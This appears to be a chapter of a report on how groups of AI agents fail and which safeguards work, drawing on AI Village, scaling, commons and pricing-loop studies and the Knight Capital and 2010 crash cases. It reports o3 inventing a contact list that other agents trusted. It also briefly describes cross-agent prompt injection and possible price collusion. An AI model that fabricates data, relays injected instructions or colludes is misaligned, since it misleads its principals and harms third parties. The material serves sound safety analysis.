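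Discussion can also lead agents to abandon a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's views and the correct minority yielded to the majority. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

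An example from outside such tests comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers each have a computer and internet access, and talk in a shared chat. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that while the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's model o3 falsely claimed that there was a contact list of 93 people. The other agents all came to believe this, and each lost more than eight hours to it. The agents were running for about two hours a day at that stage, so this was roughly four days' work.

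The agents lost only some time in an experiment, and they still brought 23 people to a park for their event. How the belief survived matters more. According to Tekofsky, o3 habitually made up plausible placeholder data when it could not find real data, and then lost track of the fact that it was fake. The claim was specific and useful, and it came from a colleague on the same project. Anyone who had asked to open the list would have found the problem. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an Asterisk magazine article that also discusses the Village, points out that other agents can write a hallucination down and base decisions on it. Written records make it harder to tell that many statements come from one source.

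Tekofsky warns against generalising from these events because the Village had only one running copy of each model, with its own accumulated memory. The events show what can happen, but not how often. Shared information also sometimes helped. When the agents competed at computer games, those that played the same games other agents reported beating scored more than they would have alone. Cutting the links between agents would therefore stop good information as well as bad.

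Two useful signs in a design are whether agents commit to an answer before seeing the others' answers, and whether they must support factual claims with evidence that another agent can open and check.

### Delegation

An agent may carry out a request simply because another agent sent it. Suppose a shop manager allows a customer-service agent to give refunds of up to £50. The agent misreads a complaint and asks the payment agent to refund £500. The payment agent is allowed to pay any amount and recognises the sender, so it pays. The manager never authorised this refund, but the £50 limit applied only to the first agent and the request did not mention it. This is an accidental form of the confused deputy that Reid and colleagues describe.

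The problem grows with the number of agents in the chain. If the payment agent passes part of the work to a third agent, that agent is even further from the manager and has less information to work from. A request can also change as it is passed along, as when "find out what a refund would cost" becomes "refund the customer".

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different principals and keep their records private. One failure it lists is scope distortion, which it treats as a more acute version of the failure to follow the task specification in Cemri and colleagues' list. Another is delegation without integration, in which an agent hands out part of a task but the result is not incorporated into the whole. This happens whether or not the agents share a principal. Some failures disappear when the agents are separate, since agents that each keep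 their own history cannot, for example, lose a shared one. But separate principals make it harder to check what someone was entitled to ask for, and Reid and colleagues note that some failures between organisations are beyond any one organisation's controls.

The receiving agent should be able to trace a request to a person and see the limits that person set. The record of those limits should be kept where the requesting agent cannot edit it, because a statement in the request such as "the manager has approved this" is only a claim by the agent that wrote it.

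Manipulated content can travel along all of these links. An outsider may hide instructions in a web page, email or document that one agent reads, and that agent may include them in its message to the next. Li and colleagues call this cross-agent injection. The planted content behaves like any other accepted error, except that somebody may have chosen it because it spreads well. An agent that reads outside material deserves particular attention if others act on its output, even if it has no important permissions itself.

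### How much the arrangement matters

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT tested how the connections between agents affect results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, giving every arrangement the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised groups had an orchestrator, an agent that assigns and reviews work. Decentralised groups debated as equals, and hybrid groups combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between the other agents.

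The best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups only 4.4 times. These are "trace-level" estimates, drawn from the text that the agents produced while working, and they reflect the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. For finished tasks, the study's estimates are only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The last column below divides each arrangement's average failure rate by the single agent's.

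| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) confirms that 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. If n agents each fail with probability p and one surviving error spoils the result, the group fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np, or n times the failure rate of one agent. The regression in the scaling study covers groups of up to four agents, so the ratio could not exceed four.

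Trace-level amplification also had no statistically significant effect on performance once the analysis controlled for other measures, such as how efficiently a group used its turns. The study gave each arrangement one fixed amplification value for all task sets, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of the arrangement's other features. The study does support the conclusion that arrangements without a reviewing step do modestly worse on average.

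The type of task made a much larger difference. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, centralised groups improved on the single agent by 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, all the groups did worse than the single agent, and independent agents did 70% worse. In one example, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, although only that last step needed its own agent. The orchestrator helped with a failure similar to the handoff problem. Agents left out previously established information in 8.3% of cases under centralised coordination, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. Hybrid groups had the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%.

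Kim, Gu and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts above that. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, a preregistered study of about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They compared a single agent that handled the whole conversation with a group in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made the changes and a policy adviser answered questions about the rules.

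The group did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. It did worse in both cases where the rule of thumb predicted a gain. Dividing the work also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, the result that matters most for harm. Other failures became cases of running out of budget or doing nothing. An agent that does nothing usually causes less damage than one that makes a wrong change, but it leaves the customer's problem unsolved.

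Yang and Shi disclose that the group had a serious handicap. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the tools that only the database agent had, and about three quarters of its orders for changes were not executed exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not run the full test with it. The result is therefore good evidence against that design but weaker evidence against groups in general. It also illustrates how much damage a bad handoff can do.

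*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) disputes the pessimistic view of large groups. It attributes their poor returns to agents reading everything the others write, without limit. In its own design, agents publish messages to a common store and cite those they find useful, and performance kept improving up to 128 agents. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without an additional agent that failed at every step. But the failing agent only returned error messages and published nothing, so this tested only whether a group can do without a member. A member that publishes a believable falsehood, as o3 did, is a much harder case.

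### Which safeguards hold up

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) places checks at the instructions given to each agent, at the handoffs between agents, and at the criteria for deciding whether the joint result is complete. These three kinds of check correspond to the three failure categories of Cemri and colleagues.

Structured handoffs, such as the booking form with compulsory fields, are easy to add and prevent the simplest omissions, but they do not ensure that the contents are right or that the sender knows what the receiver needs. Yang and Shi's orchestrator wrote its orders in a structured format, and the mismatches still occurred because it had no access to the tools' requirements. Cemri and colleagues similarly doubt that standard message formats will fix misalignment between agents, because the failures they saw occurred even among agents within one program. Yang and Shi's system did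 have a more robust safeguard: the surrounding program blocked any attempt to change the database during a read-only task. Such a block works even if the agent has misunderstood its task, so it is especially suitable against delegation errors.

Better evidence supports checking the final result against the original task. Cemri and colleagues added such a check to ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, and task success rose by 15.6%. Giving the agents clearer roles raised it by 9.4%. Both figures come from ChatDev alone, and many tasks still failed after the changes. The check has to concern the task itself, since ChatDev's earlier reviews had passed a chess program because the code compiled, without comparing it with the rules of chess.

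The checker also needs evidence of its own. In a group described in *MonoScale* (2026), the agent verifying a claim searched for more text and found further passages repeating the same error. When the system instead sent the question to an agent that could read images, that agent found the right answer in a figure in the original scientific paper. This kind of check would have ended the AI Village episode quickly if the agents had been required to open the contact list before using it.

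Mixing models from different developers is the weakest of the three on present evidence. The AI Village used models from different developers, and the false list still spread to every agent. One case cannot show that mixing never helps, but measurements also suggest that it adds little. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed groups on a web research task. The centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, and the decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix. Mixing is worthwhile only if the models make different mistakes on the task, which an organisation can test by comparing their wrong answers on past cases.

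Another option is to limit which agents read what, and the spread number, R, can be used to compare this with the other options. With three readers and an acceptance rate of 0.3, removing one reader lowers R from 0.9 to 0.6. Better checking that lowers the acceptance rate to 0.2 has the same effect. Removing a reader has no downside if that agent did not need the information, whereas extra checking takes time and money on every message.

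A check at the end of a task can stop a wrong report from reaching the customer, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible step halfway through. Such a step has to be checked before the agent takes it, and the check should compare it with the principal's original request, because the latest message may already contain the error.

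## Tracing harm from agents that each work as designed

The checks described so far are meant to find mistakes, but a group of agents can do harm even when none of them makes one. Suppose a program prices second-hand books at 27% above a rival's price. If the rival is a person who charges $40, the program sets its price at about $51, and its owner can fill an order by buying the rival's copy and keeping the difference. A tester who examined only this program would find nothing wrong. But it could still cause trouble, depending on how the rival's price responds, and that price may be set by another program that the tester has never seen.

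*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, calls a behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can deduce it from the parts alone. It notes that a system can behave badly even when each part behaves well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticises developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It adds that agents loyal to their own principals can still conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

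### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone would want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The failure rate is weak evidence about real roads, because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules and the models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old. But each model had learned the correct rules for its own country, and this training made the pair fail more often.

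Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for anyone else. This broad definition covers wars, lawsuits, and fishing boats that together empty a lake.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete. For example, rival sellers' pricing programs might keep prices high together, and Hammond and colleagues give the German retail petrol market as a case. The sellers earn more at the buyers' expense, so a seller that checks only whether its own program is doing well has no reason to object.

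Better models should miscoordinate less because they can communicate, except where they must decide in a split second or communicating takes too many resources. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as models improve, since a more capable agent can pursue a selfish goal more effectively.

They also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. The examples in this table are invented.

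| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A selling agent has a record of a machine's faults and the buying agent has none |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link changes the whole group | A supplier updates one agent, and fifty others that read its output change their orders |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Firms keep the bidding agent that wins most contracts, which is the one that overstates what the firm can deliver |
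| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in feedback loops | Two pricing programs push each other's prices up |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | Two delivery agents could take turns at a loading bay, but each blocks it in case the other does |
| Emergent agency | The group can do something that no member can | One agent collects addresses, one writes letters and one posts them, and together they run a mail fraud |
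| Multi-agent security | Groups create new ways to attack or be attacked | A thousand agents each send a modest number of requests and together overload a website |

The factors overlap. Network effects include the spreading and correlated errors already discussed, and Hammond and colleagues classify the 2010 stock market crash under both network effects and destabilising dynamics. The list is more useful for raising questions about a design than for classifying incidents afterwards.

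### Loops that grow

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. He tracked the prices and described the pattern in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

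Both rules make business sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract orders. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a margin.

Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 in each round. Starting from $100, the price after n rounds is:

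100 × 1.268429ⁿ

| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | about $1,080 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

At one round a day, 52 rounds take about seven and a half weeks. The $100 starting price is an assumption, because the book was already listed in the millions when Eisen first saw it. But from any ordinary starting price, a book in this loop would reach the millions within a few months.

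If one agent multiplies the price by a and the other by b, the price grows when ab is greater than 1, shrinks when ab is less than 1 and stays the same when ab equals 1. With more agents in the loop, the same rule applies to the product of all their factors. Many agents do not respond in proportion, but a similar test works for them. If a small change in one agent's output is larger after going once round the loop, the loop amplifies it.

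Applying this rule requires both sellers' factors, and each seller knew only its own. With bordeebook's factor fixed at 1.270589, the price rises if the other seller undercuts by less than about 21% and falls if it undercuts by more. Anyone who knew both factors could have predicted the result with a calculator.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so bordeebook's rule was apparently still running. The harm was small. Buyers could choose from fifteen used copies starting at $35.54, and the sellers lost at most a few sales. Programs that buy and sell at each new price could lose money quickly in a similar loop.

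A loop can also repeat for a long time without growing. If one program changes a spelling and another changes it back, each repeats its edit every time it runs. Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017) studied the bots that maintain Wikipedia, such as those that repair links, and reported that some had reversed one another's edits for years. Geiger and Halfaker later examined the same kind of edits and found that most of the reversals were routine maintenance rather than conflict, as when one bot updates a link that another had set correctly at the time. A count of reversals is therefore weak evidence of harm, although an edit war between bots wastes computing time and can leave readers with a page that keeps changing.

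### A shared stock that runs out

Five agents draw on a stock of 100 units, such as the fish in a lake. After each round the remaining stock doubles, up to 100. If each agent takes 10, the group takes 50, the remaining 50 doubles to 100, and this can continue forever. If each takes 15, the group takes 75, and the remaining 25 doubles to 50. In the second round the agents try to take 75 again, which uses up the stock.

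| Each agent takes | Stock at the start of each round | Stock runs out in | Total per agent over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 100, 100, … | Never | 120 |
| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Round 4 | 39 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40 | Round 3 | 32 |
| 15 | 100, 50 | Round 2 | 25 |

(These totals assume that the agents share the last of the stock equally.)

If each of the five agents takes 11 units a round instead of 10, each loses two thirds of what it could have had. An agent also loses if it alone takes more. If four take 10 and one takes 15, the group takes 55, the same total as when each takes 11, and the stock again fails in the fourth round. The greedy agent ends with about 51 units instead of 120.

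A test of one agent would miss this, because a single agent could take 50 units from the lake every round without exhausting it. In that test, taking 15 would look cautious.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues gave this problem to groups of five agents running on the same language model. Their simulation, GovSim, lasted 12 simulated months and had three versions, set in a fishery, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. Agents chose their harvests privately and then talked. The instructions avoided encouraging greed or cooperation. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the other models never did, and several exhausted the resource in the first month of every run.

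Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. A hint about consequences also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the hint as a warning that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. But when the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate dropped from 53.3% to 33.3%.

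Those models are now old. More recent experiments give mixed results, but their rules differ, so their numbers are not directly comparable with GovSim's original numbers or with each other.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a similar pool. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results sustained the pool in all five runs, much better than in 2024. Part of the improvement may come from the payoffs, since each agent also earned an equal share of whatever the group left in the pool. Borah then gave one agent more power. A "king" moved last, could see what the others had taken and could take everything that remained. With a king, GPT-5 went from succeeding in all five runs to succeeding in none, and only GPT-4o still succeeded every time. A "boss" also moved last but had the same harvest limit as the others, and GPT-5 succeeded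 in all five runs with a boss.

In the second experiment, reported in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents acted as households that make and use electricity and share an energy reserve. The agents could not communicate and were told to keep their own supply going. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three drained the reserve below the level at which it refills fastest, and at 20% they did so by rounds 5 to 7. Afterwards the agents relied more on backup energy, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

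This was avoidable. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before it. The language models behaved as if the future mattered much less. Two of the three are small, cheap versions, so stronger models may do better. Still, a developer who tested these agents only when energy was plentiful would have approved them.

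### Many agents reacting to one signal

A feedback loop can involve many agents. Suppose a town's home batteries all use the same controller, which charges the battery when the latest electricity price is below 12p a unit. The price is 8p when no battery is charging and 16p when all of them are, and it rises evenly in between. When the price is 8p, every battery charges, which raises the price to 16p. Then every battery stops, and the price returns to 8p. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so every household pays 16p whenever it charges. If half of the batteries charged at a time, the price would be 12p.

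In synchronised switching, each controller follows a sensible rule and reads the price correctly. The rule fails because the other controllers respond to the same price at the same time, which changes it.

Varied thresholds help if they are spread widely enough. Suppose the owners choose their own thresholds, spread evenly between 4p and 20p. At 8p, 75% of the batteries charge, which raises the price to 14p. The share charging then falls to 37.5%, rises to 56%, falls to 47%, and settles at half. But if the thresholds are spread evenly between only 8p and 16p, the town still swings between everyone and no one charging. The rule for loops explains the difference, because each swing is half as large as the last with the wide spread but the same size with the narrow one.

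The scenarios of Darius and colleagues include herding by trading agents in a smart grid, an electricity network that software helps to balance. Their exploratory method identifies what might happen but doesn't estimate how often. For language-model agents, the closest experimental evidence is from Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*. Two copies of one model had to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, without communicating. If both chose the same target in a step, neither got it. With the randomness in the model's output switched off, the pair never finished a run, because both copies kept choosing the same target and then revising their choices in the same way. This happened even when one copy was called "Leader" and the other "Follower".

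Randomness helps less than one might expect. If two agents choose independently from eight targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they choose different ones is at most 7/8. With six targets left it is at most 5/6, then 3/4, then 1/2. The chance of clearing the table without a collision is therefore at most:

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Instructing each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the share that matched its role raised success within ten steps to 99.3%, compared with 40.7% for a standard method in which each agent reasons about the scene and then acts. The instruction also helped in GovSim, run here without communication. Groups given it kept the resource alive for about 85% of the 12 rounds on average, compared with about 27% for groups using the standard method. The method's inventors ran these tests, and the main ones used a single model,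 Qwen3.5, so the method needs independent trials, though the failure it addresses is easy to reproduce.

### How new the problem is

Economists and political scientists have studied most of these problems for decades. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace the shared-stock problem to a 1954 model of a fishery and cite a 1993 argument that artificial agents could recreate it. Borah's game comes from an experiment in which human participants played bosses and kings. People also copy each other's prices and rush to sell when everyone else does. This suggests that the old remedies should work and that AI adds little except new vocabulary. Hammond and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they say that their risk factors are not specific to AI.

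They reply that the differences between AI systems and people change which problems arise and what can be done about them. Speed is the most convincing difference. The Amazon loop ran for at least a week while Eisen watched before anyone corrected it, and each round took a day. At one round a second, the same 52 rounds would take less than a minute. Many old remedies depend on somebody noticing the problem. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can sustain a shared resource by monitoring each other and punishing offenders with penalties that increase in steps, but a fast loop does not leave time for this.

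Scale also matters, because a developer who has paid to train a model can run millions of copies of it. Direct evidence is limited, however, because the experiments above used groups of two to five agents.

Whether it helps or hurts for agents to be identical copies depends on whether they have some way to tell who should do what. A crowd of people usually includes some who are slow, stubborn or asleep, which keeps everyone from rushing to do the same thing at once, and a crowd of copies may lack that variation. But Yuan and colleagues solved the collision problem by relying on the copies to reason alike and reach the same division of work. One correction can also reach every copy at once.

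The objection is largely right about causes but weaker about safeguards, because a remedy that depends on people reacting in time must instead be built into the software or the environment.

### Quotas, delays and joint tests

A quota is the natural safeguard for a shared stock, but it has to change with the size of the stock. A fixed quota of 10 units each is safe only while the lake is full. If disease cuts the stock to 80, the group takes 50 and the remaining 30 double to 60. The next round leaves 10, which double to 20, and the round after that empties the lake. A quota that allows the group 40% of the current stock would leave 48 of the 80 units, and the stock would recover to 96 and then to 100.

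The quota must also apply to every agent and be low enough to protect the pool. In Borah's game the ordinary limit was 30 units per agent, so four agents at the limit could take the entire pool of 120. A limit per agent is also not enough if a principal can run ten copies and claim ten shares. A limit per principal avoids this but requires a reliable record of which principal each agent belongs to.

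In a feedback loop, a cap on a value does more than a limit on how fast it can rise. If bordeebook's program had refused to go above $1,000, the rise from $100 would have stopped after ten rounds. A rule that no price may rise by more than 10% a round would only have slowed the rise, so that the price took about 130 rounds to reach $23 million, giving anyone watching more time to step in.

Delays work best against synchronised switching, provided that they differ between agents. If every battery waits an hour, they all still switch together, an hour later. If each controller instead has a one-in-four chance of acting on a price signal, and otherwise carries on as before, the share of batteries charging moves between about 43% and 58%. The price moves between about 11.5p and 12.6p, even though every controller still has the same threshold.

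Only some of these safeguards work when one organisation applies them alone. Reid and colleagues place the shared stock among the failures beyond any single organisation's controls, because four agents that take 15 each will empty the lake in three rounds even if the fifth takes nothing. The battery owner who delays alone changes nothing either. But either seller could have ended the pricing loop with a ceiling in its own program, without the other's cooperation or knowledge, because breaking any one link stops a loop. An organisation that cannot control the other agents should therefore look first for loops that pass through its own agents.

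Joint testing means running agents together and measuring what happens over many rounds to whatever they share. The experiments above suggest that a test should include a shortage, an agent with more power than the rest, a selfish newcomer and a period without communication, since each broke groups that had seemed stable. It should also include several copies of the same agent, because they may collide where different programs would not.

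A company usually cannot obtain its rivals' agents for such a test, but it can simulate a range of responses. The owner of the book-pricing program could have tried it against rivals that undercut by 30%, 10% and 0.2%. The price would have fallen in the first case and risen without limit in the other two. How well simulations predict real behaviour is still uncertain, and Hammond and colleagues call for studies comparing them with actual deployments.

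## Assessing financial loss

In the worked example, the company could calculate its £2,460 loss from an invoice, a refund and a transport bill. Many financial losses leave no such trail, and some fall on people who never learn of them. There are four main forms:

- *Bad trades and purchases.* An agent buys or sells the wrong thing, the wrong amount or at the wrong price, and its principal pays.
- *Runaway running costs.* Agents spend more on computing than their work is worth, which can happen even if they have no access to a bank account.
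- *Losses to counterparties.* The other side of a deal pays too much, receives too little or never gets a promised refund.
- *Overcharging.* Pricing agents keep prices above the level that competition would produce, and each of many customers pays slightly more.

For trades, purchases and running costs, an assessor can set an upper bound before anything goes wrong. Let L be the spending limit, a the average cost of one action, r the number of actions per minute and T the number of minutes until somebody can stop the agent. Then:

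largest exposure = the smaller of L and a × r × T

If a buying agent can place four £200 orders a minute, and a person needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and switch the agent off, the exposure is £24,000. A £5,000 spending limit would cap the loss at that amount, but the agent would reach it in just over six minutes, so the limit has to block orders automatically. The 30 minutes runs from the first wrong order to the last, so it includes the time it takes to find somebody with the authority to stop the agent.

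The loss is the part of the exposure that nobody recovers. Exposures add up unless the agents share a limit, so ten agents with a £5,000 limit each can commit £50,000. The formula also fails for deals that can lose more than their initial cost, such as selling borrowed shares, which the agent must buy back later at whatever price they have reached. For these deals, the limit should apply to the total value of what the agent has bought or owes.

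| Form | Upper bound | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad trades and purchases | The smaller of L and a × r × T | A limit that blocks further orders |
| Running costs | The same, with a as the cost of one call to a model | One cap for all the agents on a job |
| Losses to counterparties | Largest loss per deal × deals made before somebody stops the agent | A check before an offer becomes binding |
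| Overcharging | Excess per sale × sales per day × days until somebody notices | A ceiling on the profit margin |

A spending limit does nothing against overcharging, because the agent is earning money for its principal.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of a faulty order router, a program that decides how and where to send customers' orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later reconstructed what happened, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

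According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight's router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg used to do this. It counted the shares that had traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when a parent order was complete. They did not test Power Peg again after the change.

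In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange with code that was supposed to replace Power Peg. The code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

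The first warnings came on 1 August, when an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of staff, starting at about 8:01 a.m. The e-mails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recognised that the parent orders were complete but did not tell the router. This handoff failure occurred in a plain rule-based system because no message was sent, rather than because one was misread.

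Unmatched trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high.

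Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. After about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it had to buy back.

The average loss was:

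$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second

This is only an average, because the loss became final as Knight closed the positions, and the SEC does not break it down by minute. As a rough guide, at this average rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

Knight's positions grew to a combined $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. If a $2 million limit had been in force, the account would have reached it in less than a second at that rate, before any person could have reacted. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so stopping at $2 million would have reduced the loss to about $140,000. This estimate assumes that trading would have stopped instantly. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading on other days, but on the same assumption, even a $100 million limit would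 have reduced the loss to roughly $7 million.

The $460 million covers only Knight's own loss. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Much of the money Knight lost went to the traders on the other side of its trades. An estimate of the total loss to everyone would have to subtract those gains, but they did not reduce the loss to Knight's owners.

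Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After the 2012 loss, it paid $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013).

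### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's router was defective, but in the crash of 6 May 2010 the main programs seem to have worked as their owners designed them to. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of the loss in the next fifteen.

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), concentrates on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $50,000. Traders were already nervous that day, and buyers were scarce.

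At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold little overnight.

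Those firms did not want to keep the contracts either, so they began to sell them, largely to one another. According to the CFTC and SEC, in 14 seconds shortly before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Trading volume was high, but few buyers meant to keep what they bought.

The selling program could not tell the difference. Its rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, although part of the volume consisted of its own contracts changing hands again. A simplified model shows how this can create a feedback loop. Let B be the contracts that others trade each minute for unrelated reasons, and h the number of times that each contract the program sells changes hands within the next minute, counting the first sale. If Sₜ is the number of contracts that the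 program sells in minute t, then:

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (B + h × Sₜ)

When 0.09 × h is below 1, sales settle at 0.09 × B ÷ (1 − 0.09 × h). With B at 20,000, the program settles at about 1,980 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once (h = 1), 3,270 if it changes hands five times and 18,000 if it changes hands ten times. If h is greater than about 11, sales keep growing until the order is finished. Nobody has measured h for that afternoon, so the model shows why the rule is dangerous but not how much of the fall the rule caused.

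By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders were waiting, less than 1% of the number in the morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard starts when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price beyond a limit, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction, as at the start of a day. When the E-mini reopened, its price stabilised and began to rise.

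The pause applied only to the E-mini, and individual shares elsewhere kept falling. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that Accenture shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. and at one cent three minutes later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

#### How far the selling program was to blame

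The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected the day after the report came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. It also said that the program made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. The regulators' figures agree on that point, since the program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause and therefore 40,000 after it.

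CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a large customer, but its figures are useful. The 5% figure suggests that the program did not keep up with the surge in volume. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of the current minute would fall to 5% if volume grew by about 80% in a minute. However, the program only sold, whereas high-frequency traders both bought and sold. A share of total volume therefore understates the program's importance if much of that volume consists of the same contracts passing back and forth.

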